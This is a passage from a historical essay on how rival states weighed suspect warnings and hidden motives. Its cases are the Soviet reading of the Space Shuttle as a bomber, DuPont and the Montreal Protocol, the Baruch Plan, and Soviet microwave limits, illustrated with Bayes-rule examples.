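The best-documented version of the argument came from two mathematicians at the Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow, Dmitry Okhotsimsky and Yuri Sikharulidze. In his memoir *Космические встречи* ("Space Encounters"), Sikharulidze (2017) recalls that in early 1975 Okhotsimsky invited him to work out what the shuttle was for, as if solving a riddle. The institute's director, Mstislav Keldysh, doubted that one man could do it, since tens of thousands of people at other organisations were trying without success. NASA had already published an answer, but treating the question as a riddle in effect ruled that answer out.

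Sikharulidze worked by elimination, comparing the shuttle with ordinary rockets at each stage of flight. He found that the shuttle had no great advantage during launch. The orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew, made up about two-thirds of the mass that reached orbit, so an ordinary rocket of similar size could have lifted roughly three times as much cargo. The heavy orbiter could manoeuvre very little once in orbit.

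The only thing the shuttle could do that capsules couldn't was land far to the side of its path, at a distance of about 2,040 km compared with 200 to 500 km for a capsule. Because the Earth turns beneath an orbiting spacecraft, the spacecraft needs that sideways range to land at its launch site after a single orbit. The Pentagon had asked for this ability. The two mathematicians concluded that the shuttle existed mainly to fly single-orbit military missions from Vandenberg, an Air Force base in California.

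Those flights would cross Eastern Europe or the Soviet Union on their first orbit. Okhotsimsky and Sikharulidze suggested that the shuttle might photograph targets there, and they also worked out how it could bomb Moscow:

1. The shuttle approaches from the south at a height of about 200 km, while most Soviet early-warning systems face north.
2. It dives into the atmosphere and releases a nuclear bomb at a height of 67 km.
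3. The bomb reaches Moscow three to four minutes later.
4. The shuttle pulls up, fires its engines to regain speed, and glides home to Vandenberg.

The plan had a mechanical flaw that the two men did not address. The shuttle's only cargo doors were on its top, and the crew could not open them during re-entry. Korhonen (2013), in *Space system “Shuttle,” part of USA’s nuclear attack arsenal?*, finds no evidence that anyone in the United States seriously considered such a mission.

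Analysts who decide that a project has a hidden purpose still have to guess what it is, and Soviet guesses about the space shuttle differed. TsNIIMash thought it was meant for beam weapons, while the mathematicians thought it was a bomber. National Geographic quotes Cathleen Lewis, a curator at the Smithsonian Institution, as saying that the Soviets speculated about it capturing or destroying satellites. At least two of these guesses must have been wrong about the shuttle's main purpose.

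Sikharulidze's answer drew heavily on his own career. In the 1960s he had worked on a Soviet "global missile", whose warhead would travel on a low single-orbit path and drop from it over the target. He had also helped to plan the return of Soviet lunar capsules, which dipped into the atmosphere, bounced out and came down again. The American attack he described combined the two, so it was a fairly pure case of mirror-imaging.

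He and Okhotsimsky also consistently interpreted the evidence as pointing to a military purpose. They wrote that a report from the American president to Congress had called the Defense Department the shuttle's main potential user, but the report had only called it an important one. They knew the shuttle would carry Spacelab, a laboratory European companies were already building, and they discussed its scientific value, but they called the civilian flights "good cover". The US Air Force wanted less than NASA did from a planned space tug, a vehicle for moving satellites between orbits, and they took this as a sign that the Air Force wanted the tug for inspecting or disabling enemy satellites.

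If a secret bomber programme would include civilian flights as cover, then civilian flights are about as likely with a bomber as without one, so no number of them can be evidence against a bomber. The same is true of anything NASA might have said or published about science in orbit.

### The decree for Buran

Many accounts of the Soviet space programme say that this study persuaded the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to build Buran, the Soviet shuttle. The dates rule that out:

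| Date in 1976 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 February | The Communist Party's Central Committee and the government order the development of Buran |
| 26 February | The Institute of Applied Mathematics prints an early version of the study |
| 24 March | Keldysh approves the study for circulation |

In *Nuking Moscow with a Space Shuttle*, Day credits the historian Bart Hendrickx with pointing this out in a 2007 book. The story had come from people who were not involved in the decision. Boris Gubanov, whose memoirs are the usual source, became chief designer of Buran and its rocket only in 1982. Emil Popov, who attended many of the meetings that led to the decision, told Hendrickx in 2005 that the study had played no role. Sikharulidze's memoir is less clear. He writes that the need for Buran was "confirmed" after Keldysh reported to the Defence Council, which fits the dates, but he also quotes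 Gubanov's version and never mentions the decree.

The suspicion was already in the decree, so the study did not create it. The decree's first objective for Buran was to counter the "likely adversary" in the military use of space. The vehicle was to carry 30 tons to orbit and bring 20 tons back, fairly close to the American figures, although its designers had not yet settled what it would look like. The historian Asif Siddiqi suggests that officials could have circulated the study to "fortify commitment" to a decision they had already made.

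The two mathematicians' reasoning impressed Keldysh, at least. By Sikharulidze's account, he set aside half an hour for their briefing and stayed for two and a half hours. He then proposed telling the Americans that the Soviet Union would treat every appearance of the shuttle over its territory as an act of aggression. Sikharulidze objected that nobody could tell an attack from a regular scientific flight.

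Some of the people who promoted the fear stood to gain from it. Hackaday (2016) says that in 1974 the head of the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission, whom it names as Vladimir Smirnov, briefed Brezhnev on an American winged vehicle that could change its orbit. It also says that overstating American capabilities always served his interests, because fear brought funding. Discover's *Real-Life Rogue One* says that military leaders used the idea of a space bomber to secure money for their own shuttle. Both are brief popular accounts, and neither shows that these men disbelieved what they said. But they suggest that Brezhnev had heard the suspicion before Sikharulidze began his research, and that some officials may have found it useful whether or not the reasoning behind it was sound.

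Other Soviet engineers did not accept the reasoning. Gleb Lozino-Lozinsky, who had designed an earlier Soviet spaceplane, was in charge of building Buran's airframe when the researchers who wrote the study came to present it. He told them that their theory was nonsense. They argued for an hour, until both sides had run out of arguments, and then he proposed that they cooperate. Although he did not believe that the American shuttle was a bomber, he had always supported building a Soviet one, the Buran engineer Valery Burdakov recalls in an interview reposted by Military Review.

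### Where the reasoning failed

The Soviet institutes were right about the shuttle's cost. *Our 20th Century Space Legacy*, from the blog 21st Century Tech, puts the cost of launching a kilogram of cargo at $10,416 when the programme ended in 2011. The figure is rough, and American prices had roughly quadrupled since the mid-1970s, but even after adjusting for inflation it is at least five times what NASA had promised.

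The error was to assume that a capable state would not build something that failed to serve its purpose. According to The Space Review, the cost justification was a lie, but the Americans were "lying to themselves". Engineers who excel at making a machine work can be poor at predicting how often anyone will want to fly it. NASA had landed people on the Moon, yet it misjudged what its next vehicle would cost.

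A state also contains several planners with different purposes. *Birds of a Feather*, which compares how the two countries designed their shuttles, starts from the premise that political and cultural factors help decide which projects get money and what form they take. The American government justified the shuttle partly by the jobs it would support in California, which had nothing to do with the Soviet Union. A project like that can make sense to the agency that runs it, the military service that gets a new launcher and the politicians whose voters build it, even if it is a poor way to launch satellites.

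In June 1974, TsNIIMash and five other institutes finished a joint study of the Soviet Union's space transport needs and concluded that a vehicle like the American shuttle made little economic sense for the country. Less than two years later, the government ordered one. At its height, the programme employed more than 150,000 people at more than 50 factories, according to *White Elephant* in Air & Space. The Soviet shuttle, Buran, flew once, without a crew, in November 1988. Igor Volk, the pilot who led its flight tests, recalled that no other design bureau was developing satellites to fit its cargo bay.

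The Soviet Union built Buran mainly to match the Americans, whose reasons for building their own shuttle it had misread. An American analyst who reasoned as Mozzhorin did would have wrongly concluded that Buran had a secret purpose.

The suspicion was partly right, because the Pentagon had shaped the shuttle and planned to launch military satellites from Vandenberg. The 1976 study cited two single-orbit missions that NASA had used to set the shuttle's requirements. One was to put a heavy payload into polar orbit, and the other was to collect such a payload and bring it home. Day notes that the returning payload had the same mass as HEXAGON, a secret American reconnaissance satellite, at 11,340 kg. That suggests a military purpose that the Air Force could not make public. But this purpose was very different from bombing Moscow, and NASA had designed both missions to avoid flying over the Soviet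 Union.

Even when a stated reason is incomplete, the missing part may not be a threat. It may be another reason that nobody is hiding, such as jobs. It may also be a secret that has little to do with the listener, or one that concerns the listener but is routine, such as better spy satellites. The Soviet analysts thought there must be more to the stated purpose and concluded that the real one was a surprise nuclear attack, without ruling out these other possibilities.

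### How much the Soviets' respect for the Americans mattered

According to The Space Review, the mathematicians made this mistake because they started by assuming that the United States was hostile and chose the more dangerous reading of ambiguous facts. Bad information may have made this easier. Siddiqi points to garbled translations and inconsistent coverage of the shuttle in the American press. The Soviet Union also had no civilian space agency, so its analysts may have found it hard to take NASA's civilian status seriously.

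Efraim Akim, who helped to present the 1976 study, told the historian James Harford that Soviet specialists saw at once that NASA's cost projections were wildly optimistic. In Air & Space's summary, "they figured there must be another motive". To conclude this, they needed some reason to reject the simplest explanation, that NASA had made a bad forecast. The reason may have been a belief that the Americans were too capable to make such a mistake, but this is an inference, since nobody quoted in these accounts says so outright.

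Respect for American engineering could be that reason. Burdakov recalled that in the mid-1970s people put the Soviet lag behind the United States at 15 years. He said the Soviet Union lacked, among other things, experience with large quantities of liquid hydrogen, reusable rocket engines and winged spacecraft. His recollection is the closest these accounts come to direct evidence of a perceived lead, but he was explaining why the Americans doubted that the Soviet Union could build a shuttle, not how Soviet analysts judged American honesty.

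Hostility could also explain the suspicion. Alexander Bashilov, who later headed the company that built Buran's airframe, said that with thousands of missiles on each side, each country saw a military meaning in every step the other took in space. Someone who thinks that way will suspect a weapon whether or not the stated purpose makes sense, and however capable the rival is. In that case, the failed cost calculation would have been a convenient argument for a conclusion already reached.

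Bayes' rule shows what respect could have added. Suppose that a listener starts with a 10% belief that a rival's project has a secret military purpose, and then finds that the public explanation fails on the numbers. The figures in this table are invented for illustration:

| How the listener sees the rival | Explanation fails if there is a secret purpose | Explanation fails if there is none | Belief in a secret purpose |
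|---|---|---|---|
| Makes planning mistakes | 50% | 30% | 16% |
| Rarely makes planning mistakes | 50% | 5% | 53% |
| Rarely makes planning mistakes and lies well | 10% | 5% | 18% |

In the second row, the calculation is (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 53%. The listener starts out no more hostile or suspicious than in the first row. Its belief in a secret purpose more than triples only because it has stopped believing that the rival makes planning mistakes.

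The third row assumes the rival is as capable at lying as it is at engineering. A state that could secretly design an orbital bomber could presumably also invent a cover story with sound arithmetic. If the listener believes that, a bad explanation is also unlikely to come from a secret programme, and the listener's suspicion falls almost to where it was for an error-prone rival. Sikharulidze remembers Keldysh saying that perhaps the Americans really did think nobody would guess what the shuttle was for. Keldysh seems to have thought they were skilled enough to plan the attack but not to hide it.

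More openness might not have helped much, since Sikharulidze writes that exhaustive information about the shuttle was already in print when he started. American officials did foresee some of the alarm. In February 1978 William Perry, then a senior Pentagon official, defended the planned launch site at Vandenberg against government auditors who thought Florida would do. He warned them that shuttles flying north from Florida over the Soviet Union could resemble missiles, and that in the worst case the Soviet response might be severe. Perry had an interest in making this claim, but the danger was plausible. He presented Vandenberg as the less alarming choice, but two years earlier Soviet mathematicians had used the planned launches from there as the basis for their whole case that the shuttle could carry out a surprise attack.

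Sikharulidze acknowledges in his memoir that the shuttle never flew from Vandenberg, but he doesn't withdraw his theory. He points out that some flights from Florida also passed over Moscow, and he repeats without objection a Soviet designer's unsupported claim that a shuttle once made the dive. He concedes that on such a flight the shuttle would have crossed almost the whole country from west to east and lost the element of surprise, which had been the reason for suspecting a bomber.

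## Warnings from the side thought to be ahead

Soviet analysts had to guess what the Americans might be hiding behind the shuttle. A state that hears a warning from the leader in a technology has less need to guess, because the lead-preserving motive, the wish to stop others from catching up, is an obvious reason to exaggerate. The argument for discounting the leader's warning runs like this:

1. The leader gains if other states stop developing the technology.
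2. It tells them that the technology is dangerous and asks them to stop.
3. It would have a reason to say so even if the technology were safe.
4. Its warning is therefore weak evidence of danger.

This reasoning is sound, because the motive makes the warning weaker evidence of danger. Listeners go wrong when they go on to conclude that the technology is safe, instead of returning to their own earlier estimate of the danger.

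The strength of a leader's motive to raise a false alarm depends on the remedy it proposes. A leader that asks others to stop while it carries on may gain a great deal. If it proposes that everyone freeze, it keeps its lead but gives up whatever it would have gained by pressing on. If it offers to destroy what it has built, it may lose its lead altogether. A leader also has less reason to raise a false alarm if it expects others not to believe it.

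Listeners can also have a motive to doubt a warning. If stopping would leave them poorer or less secure, they would like the warning to be false, and they can use the leader's self-interest as a respectable excuse for ignoring it. In the dispute over the ozone layer, both the Americans who called for limits and the Europeans who resisted them had money at stake. Scientists later confirmed that the danger was real, so researchers can check how far each side's suspicions were right.

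### How American companies came to want limits

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap, non-toxic gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine. Chlorine breaks down ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation that can cause cancer. The reaction doesn't use up the chlorine, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

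*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how the American company DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, responded. At first, DuPont argued that the science was too uncertain to justify restrictions, and that industries that depended on CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people. It also pledged to stop making the chemicals if credible research showed a significant threat.

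American consumers turned against CFC spray cans before the research was finished. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. Other companies followed, and federal agencies then moved to end most uses of CFCs in aerosols. European governments rejected this approach, so ICI in Britain and Atochem in France kept selling CFCs for spray cans.

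DuPont and other American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the aerosol ban. It also left them with more factories than they needed, and inflation-adjusted CFC prices stayed flat for over a decade. Their European competitors could largely ignore the warning that led to the ban. If the United States restricted CFCs again on its own, the American companies would probably lose business again.

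### DuPont changes its position

By the mid-1980s CFC production was rising again because of growing demand for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began to review how this growth would affect the ozone layer. They found that it would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested, and concluded that production should go no higher. Senior managers accepted this conclusion, and in September DuPont announced its support for international limits.

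DuPont's announcement was cautious for a company that critics would accuse of spreading alarm to make money. In a statement sent with a letter of 26 September 1986, it said that CFCs posed no immediate danger at current levels and that measurements showed no persistent change in total global ozone over 20 years. However, nobody could specify a safe rate of growth, and all the models predicted significant ozone losses if emissions rose to between three and five times their current level. DuPont therefore thought it "prudent to limit world-wide emissions" while research continued. It added that only cooperation between countries would work, partly because controls raised questions of trade and economic fairness, and in saying so it came fairly close to acknowledging its own commercial interest.

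European producers suspected that a technical breakthrough in substitutes had prompted the announcement. Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, describes a broader suspicion among observers that DuPont wanted governments to create a market for substitutes that the company could then capture.

The observers were largely right about DuPont's interest. CFCs had become a barely profitable commodity, while the company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Only a few large companies could compete in substitutes, which were hard to make and required investments of hundreds of millions of dollars. Customers would not buy the more expensive chemicals while CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to take CFCs off the market. Customers could absorb the extra cost if they had to, because these chemicals made up only a small part of the price of a refrigerator.

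There was less evidence for the suspicion of a breakthrough. DuPont had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s and had identified several, but all were too toxic or too expensive. It withdrew funding in the early 1980s, after reports from the National Academy of Sciences lowered the predicted ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%. None of this was secret, and DuPont pointed out in a 1986 statement that it had published its findings in 1980. It estimated that companies would need about five years to produce the alternatives in volume.

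DuPont didn't behave like a company with a finished substitute for CFCs, although it might have been lying about the five years and the Europeans could not inspect its laboratories. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to end the use of CFCs within ten years, while DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30. A company with a secret substitute ready for sale would have wanted its competitors' product off the market sooner. DuPont also revived its research programme in 1986 and committed more than $30 million to it in 1988 and $45 million in 1989. When it announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, it warned that substitutes might not be ready in time. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, it also raised the possibility of redesigning airtight buildings to let in the breeze.

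DuPont's race with its main British competitor, ICI, also turned out to be close. In 1989 DuPont said it would start commercial production of HFC-134a, a leading substitute for CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, by the end of 1990. Observers expected ICI's first plant to open only several months later. DuPont did have an advantage in money, experience and some old research in 1986, but it was moderate, and the Europeans had thought it decisive.

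### How closely DuPont's claims followed its interests

Maxwell and Briscoe's account makes it possible to set what DuPont said about the danger beside what it stood to gain at the time:

| When | DuPont's position | DuPont's interest |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | The science is too uncertain for restrictions | CFCs are a growing business |
| September 1986 | No immediate danger, but the world should limit emissions | Limits would create a market for dearer substitutes |
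| March 1988 | CFC production should end | The company is already moving to substitutes |
| 1990 | Society needs HCFCs, a milder kind of ozone-depleting chemical, during the transition | DuPont plans to meet up to 40% of future CFC demand with them |
| 1991 | The EPA should speed up the end of CFCs | DuPont is bringing substitutes to market |

A listener who saw only this table would have good reason to give little weight to what DuPont said. DuPont executives insisted that they had only followed the science, and one testified that nobody had discussed money the week the company decided to end CFC production. Maxwell and Briscoe don't find this convincing, because managers had already made the important commercial choice in 1986. The executive may still have been telling the truth, since that earlier choice had left little about money to discuss.

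But self-interest doesn't explain the timing very well. By about 1980 DuPont had lost part of its market and identified possible substitutes, yet it spent several years opposing further limits. A cynic could reply that worldwide limits had little chance in those years, and that a warning would only have brought tighter rules at home. That is plausible, but it means that profit became a reason to warn only after production had started to grow again and scientists had made a discovery that alarmed the public.

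European companies' views also changed with their products. ICI moved more decisively than DuPont into HFCs, which contain no chlorine, and tried to persuade the British government that an early switch to them was feasible. Falkner recounts that this helped to reverse the two sides' roles. By the early 1990s most European governments were pressing for an early end to HCFCs, while the United States, which had led the campaign against CFCs, was less eager. Someone who judged claims about the chemistry by the motives of the people making them would have had to switch which side they distrusted within about five years, even though chlorine's effect on ozone had not changed.

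### What changed European positions

Most of what outsiders know about the European side of the talks comes from an opponent, the chief American negotiator. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, prepared for a Senate committee almost 20 years after the talks, Benedick (2005) describes the European Community as the main opponent of controls and says it relied largely on self-serving data from a few chemical companies. He also recalls that his team came across an official European instruction written on Atochem's letterhead.

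Benedick had an interest in presenting the American side as guided by science and the European side as guided by industry. He calls American companies "more pragmatic than ideological" and says little about what they hoped to earn. His account is more credible where it is unfavourable to his own side. He concedes that during the talks the case for controls rested on unproven theories, that the models sometimes contradicted one another, and that opponents within the US administration tried to have him dismissed.

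He gives much of the credit to a joint scientific assessment that began in 1984. About 150 scientists of various nationalities worked on it for more than a year and produced three volumes totaling nearly 1,100 pages. Americans led the work, but its sponsors included the German research ministry and the European Commission. European governments could not easily dismiss the result as an American sales pitch because European bodies had helped produce it.

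The joint assessment mattered more than anyone's opinion of DuPont. Suppose a European official thought the danger 20% likely and gave DuPont's warning a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. The warning would raise the official's belief to 27%, and a joint assessment with a ratio of 9 would then raise it to 77%. If the official ignored DuPont, the assessment alone would raise the belief from 20% to 69%. The gap between 77% and 69% should be even smaller, because DuPont's scientists used models and assumptions similar to those in the assessment, so their warning was not fully independent evidence.

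British scientists made the second major contribution to the science in 1985, when they reported that ozone above their station at Halley Bay, Antarctica, was about 40% lower in early spring than in the 1960s. The British government strongly opposed controls, so nobody could attribute the finding to an American wish to hold back European industry. American satellites had missed the loss because their computers rejected readings so far below what the models predicted.

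Benedick says that Britain stopped funding the Antarctic mission in 1985 for political reasons, and that the American chemical industry's trade association made up the shortfall. He was an opponent of Britain's, so his account of its motives may be biased. The American companies hoped that controls would prove unnecessary, yet they paid for research that might show controls were needed. Their payment is better evidence that they wanted to know the truth than any statement about following the science.

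The discovery of the ozone hole probably did more to create urgency than to settle the science. During the talks, most researchers treated the hole as an anomaly, since their models had not predicted it and natural causes might have explained it. But the word "hole" frightened people more than talk of a slow decline would have. Maxwell and Briscoe call the discovery a political trigger, even if it wasn't a scientific one.

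European companies also had their own reasons to change course. ICI and Atochem were large enough to develop substitutes and could hope to profit from more expensive chemicals, just as DuPont did. In January 1987 their industry body accepted limits on world production, but only limits that allowed some further growth. Atochem opposed the Montreal Protocol until the end of the negotiations, then declared its support soon after governments signed it in September 1987. The protocol required signatories to halve CFC production by 2000.

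Political procedure also helped. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), which draws on more than 35 interviews in four countries, notes that a committee of the past, present and future chairs of Europe's environment ministers initially drafted the Community's position. The chair changed every six months, and once Britain had left the committee, the remaining members could support stricter controls, although Britain could still block them in the full group. A change like this can shift a government's position without changing anyone's mind about the danger.

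The ozone hole and the joint assessment were both public before the formal talks opened in late 1986, but European negotiators went on resisting strong controls. This suggests that scientific evidence alone was not enough. The evidence did rule out doing nothing, and it shaped the negotiations. The models predicted losses mainly if emissions kept growing, so the argument in early 1987 was about how much growth to allow. Commercial interest better explains why European companies stopped fighting controls, since Atochem changed its position within weeks of the signing, months before scientists had found ozone losses over Europe.

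That proof came in March 1988, when an international panel reported that ozone had already declined by 1.7–3% over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6% in winter. The panel also blamed CFCs for the Antarctic losses. In March 1989, according to a New York Times headline cited in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, 12 European countries agreed to ban the chemicals. In 1990 governments meeting in London agreed to end production by 2000. The stronger evidence seems to have moved governments from limiting CFCs to banning them, although by then the companies also had substitutes to sell.

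*Banning chlorofluorocarbons* offers a different explanation, in which a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials first influenced the United States and DuPont, the largest producer. Once these two had changed their positions, other governments and companies faced a different situation. If this is right, many Europeans adjusted to American policy without trusting American motives. The explanation fits the evidence fairly well, since nothing in these accounts suggests that the Europeans became less suspicious of DuPont.

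The accounts are a limited test of how a perceived lead affects trust. The suspicious parties were mostly companies in allied countries, so they were far less hostile than military rivals. The lead that made the Europeans suspicious was also in substitutes, while the warning was about CFCs, which both sides had made for decades. DuPont had no special access to the stratosphere, and European scientists could check its claims, whereas a rival's scientists could not check a state's claims about a weapon that only it has built.

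### Poorer countries and the price of the remedy

Industrialised countries consumed more than 80% of CFCs, and developing countries separately objected that they should not have to pay for damage they had not caused. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early in the negotiations that ozone was a "rich man's problem" and needed a "rich man's solution". Developing countries also expected to lose business, because small producers could not compete in the market for complicated substitutes.

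This complaint concerned the remedy rather than the science. In London in 1990, the industrialised countries agreed to create a fund to help poorer countries with the costs of replacing CFCs, and promised to ease their access to the technology for making substitutes. They refused to make their companies license it, so DuPont and its competitors kept much of their advantage. Developing countries nonetheless came to accept timetables for ending their own use of CFCs.

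The settlement didn't change the leaders' motive, but it compensated the countries that would otherwise have borne the cost. Payment can overcome this kind of objection because it doesn't require anyone to trust the country giving the warning. It works less well when the country hearing the warning fears for its security, as the Soviet Union did in 1946.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs when its representative, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan for controlling atomic energy to a United Nations commission on 14 June 1946. An international authority would take charge of atomic development, and countries would exchange information and accept controls in stages. The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a draft treaty to ban the bomb. The proposals differed most over what should happen first:

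| | American plan | Soviet draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| First step | International control and inspection | A ban on making and using atomic weapons |
| Existing bombs | The United States keeps them until adequate controls exist | Their owners destroy them within three months |
| Punishing violations | No country can veto a penalty | Each country passes its own laws, with severe penalties, within six months |

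Each government wanted the other to take the risk first. The American plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still had the bomb. The Soviet draft instead required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could reliably check that the Soviet Union wasn't building its own.

On 29 October 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the Baruch Plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. A newspaper report in the archive Papers Past also quotes him calling it "egotistical". The UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948) records Gromyko describing the plan as a kind of international trust that would let American financial and industrial monopolies run atomic energy as they saw fit.

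None of them denied that the bomb was dangerous. In February 1947, Gromyko told the UN Security Council (*Hundred and Sixth Meeting*, 1947) that atomic bombs were weapons of aggression, suited mainly to attacks on large cities. He said that women, children, the old and the sick would be the first victims, and that countries had even more reason to ban the bomb than poison gas, which they had already agreed to ban. He used the danger to argue for the Soviet remedy and against the American one.

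Soviet leaders could hardly have denied the danger of the atomic bomb. The United States had already used it on two cities, so nobody had to take Baruch's word for what it could do. European companies in the early 1980s could point to real uncertainty about ozone, and they took the leader's motive as a reason to doubt the danger itself. Suspicion of a leader weakens its warnings most when listeners can't observe the danger for themselves, which is one reason such suspicion matters in Chinese replies to American calls to slow AI.

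The Soviet complaint about American interests was at least partly justified. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, explains that the United States refused to give up its bombs without adequate controls because it was rapidly reducing its other forces and saw Soviet troops in Europe as a threat. American officials disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the plan as a whole. They could want to keep the bomb for protection and still sincerely want to control it, but the plan would have let the United States keep its monopoly during the years when it mattered most.

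Gromyko himself gave a reason to think the motive was limited when he told the Security Council that no country could keep an atomic monopoly indefinitely and that everyone seemed to agree on this. A leader that expects to lose its lead has a strong reason to freeze the competition while it can. It also has an honest reason to fear what will happen once others catch up, so it may most sincerely believe the warning that listeners find most suspicious.

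American officials were equally suspicious of the Soviet proposal. In a June 1946 telegram, the American ambassador in Moscow called it "thoroughly disingenuous" (Smith 1946, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*). He thought Moscow wanted to claim moral leadership and draw attention away from inspection. He could not accuse the Soviet Union of protecting a lead, because it was behind, but a country in that position gains if the leader disarms.

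Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a Soviet scientific adviser, saw the same weakness. On 12 October 1946 he warned his government that it appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification. Molotov proposed adding permanent international inspection to the Soviet position on 7 November, and Stalin approved the change two days later. Criticism had improved the text of the Soviet proposal, but neither side gave way on the order of the steps or on the veto. On 30 December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Moscow could veto the plan in the Security Council, and it went no further.

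A plan that served American interests less might not have won Stalin over either. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. The Wilson Center suggests that criticising the plan while offering a coherent alternative helped him deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, whether or not he thought agreement was possible. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin knew well that Truman would not give up his.

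## Warnings from the side thought to be behind

A state that is behind in a technology can also benefit from warning about it. A leading state that believes the warning may slow down, spend money on precautions or even destroy its weapons, as the Soviet Union proposed in 1946. Listeners may discount such a warning because they doubt the competence or sincerity of the state giving it. The state may lack the knowledge to judge the danger, or it may want to hold back a competitor it cannot match.

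These doubts can weaken a warning by the same amount and still call for different checks. Suppose, as before, that the listener starts with a 20% belief in the danger and that an insincere speaker always warns. The figures are invented:

| What the listener doubts | Chance the laggard judges correctly | Chance it is sincere | Belief after the warning | Belief if the laggard proves sincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
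| Competence | 60% | 100% | 27% | 27% |
| Sincerity | 90% | 40% | 27% | 69% |

Both warnings have a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The listener may then learn that the laggard means what it says, perhaps because it follows its own warning even though doing so hurts it. That resolves doubt about the laggard's sincerity, but to resolve doubt about its competence, the listener has to examine the laggard's evidence or collect its own.

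During the Cold War, Americans raised both doubts about the same Soviet claim, that even weak microwaves affect the human body.

### Limits a thousand times apart

Microwaves are high-frequency radio waves, used in radar, telephone relay towers and microwave ovens. Strong ones heat living tissue much as an oven heats food. Researchers measure exposure by the power that falls on each square centimetre of the body, in milliwatts (thousandths of a watt) or microwatts (millionths).

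Koslov's 1981 article *Radiophobia* gives the American and Soviet exposure limits. The American limit was 10 milliwatts, or 10,000 microwatts. It was a standards institute's voluntary recommendation, and the country had no legal limit on people's exposure. The official Soviet limit was 10 microwatts for people who worked a 40-hour week and 1 microwatt for the general public, which were a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the American limit.

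The Americans had set their limit by starting from exposures that injured people and applying a safety factor of ten. A calculation of how much heat the body can shed happened to give about the same limit. Neither method would have detected harm from anything other than heat. *The Origins of U.S. Safety Standards for Microwave Radiation* (Steneck, Cook and colleagues, 1980) traces the limit, which the institute adopted in 1966, to values as well as research.

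Soviet officials regarded any perceptible change in the environment as pollution, so an experiment that found an effect could justify a limit even if the effect did no harm. Americans weighed risks against benefits and set limits some margin below the level known to cause harm. Koslov illustrates the difference with a healthy person who runs up two flights of stairs. The runner's pulse and blood pressure rise, which is a real effect, but they return to normal within minutes.

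A Soviet and an American official could have agreed about every experiment and still set very different exposure limits. The Soviet limit reflected both a judgment about risk and a decision about how much protection to require, so an American who took it to mean that 10 microwatts would injure a worker was inferring too much.

### How Americans judged the Soviet studies

Soviet and East European laboratories also reported changes in animals' bodies and behaviour at far lower exposures than Western researchers did. Their surveys of workers described headaches, sweating, palpitations, nervousness and loss of appetite.

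Koslov found several faults in this work:

- Most surveys of workers had no comparison group, or an inadequate one.
- Some laboratories had measured their microwaves badly, so the true strength may have been about ten times what they reported.
- Journals published papers that proper review would have stopped.
- Soviet physiologists, in the tradition of Ivan Pavlov, accepted subjective observation of an animal's behaviour where Western ones wanted a measurable bodily change.

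The missing comparison groups were the most serious fault. Many people have headaches and feel nervous, so a survey of radar workers alone cannot show whether radar is the cause. A more recent study of radar workers with a proper comparison group found no difference.

The measurement errors explain less than they seem to. If a laboratory reported an effect at 10 microwatts when the true figure was 100, the effect still occurred at a hundredth of the American limit.

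Koslov was not neutral. He had run the Pentagon's research on the subject, the armed forces depended on radar, and he wrote the article to attack what he considered an irrational American fear of radiation. But he objected to particular methods, which other scientists could check, and he did not apply his objections equally to all Soviet research. He noted, for instance, that even Soviet colleagues did not necessarily accept a Kiev group's reports of effects below 100 microwatts.

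He had also admitted to the State Department in 1965 that Western countries had very little data on weak microwaves, while Soviet scientists had published an extremely large amount. The side with the stricter limits had therefore at least done more research. A country can be ahead in building a technology but behind in studying its effects on people. Listeners who doubt a rival's competence because it lags in building a technology tend to assume that it also lags in studying those effects.

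### The beam at the embassy

In about 1953, American officials discovered that someone was aiming microwaves at their embassy in Moscow. *Microwave Irradiation of the U.S. Embassy in Moscow* (1979), a staff report of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, puts the beam at about 5 microwatts at its strongest point on the building between 1963 and 1975. The American limit was 2,000 times higher, so by that standard there was no health problem to investigate.

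Koslov's office started investigating in 1965 because it could not confirm any other obvious purpose for the beam. He suggested to the State Department that the Soviet Union might be trying to affect the nervous systems of embassy staff. The idea depended on Soviet studies, since Western scientists had hardly looked for such effects. The Soviet research had not moved Washington to change its limit for safety reasons, but it was worth testing as a clue to what a hostile government might be doing to American diplomats.

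This was reasoning by elimination, like that of the Soviet mathematicians who decided that the Space Shuttle was a bomber. Koslov, however, called the effects "problematical" and asked for an experiment. The beam's purpose is still disputed. The Foreign Service Journal (2022) describes one theory, that the beam activated listening devices the Soviets had hidden in the building before the Americans moved in. If so, it was not meant to affect anyone's health.

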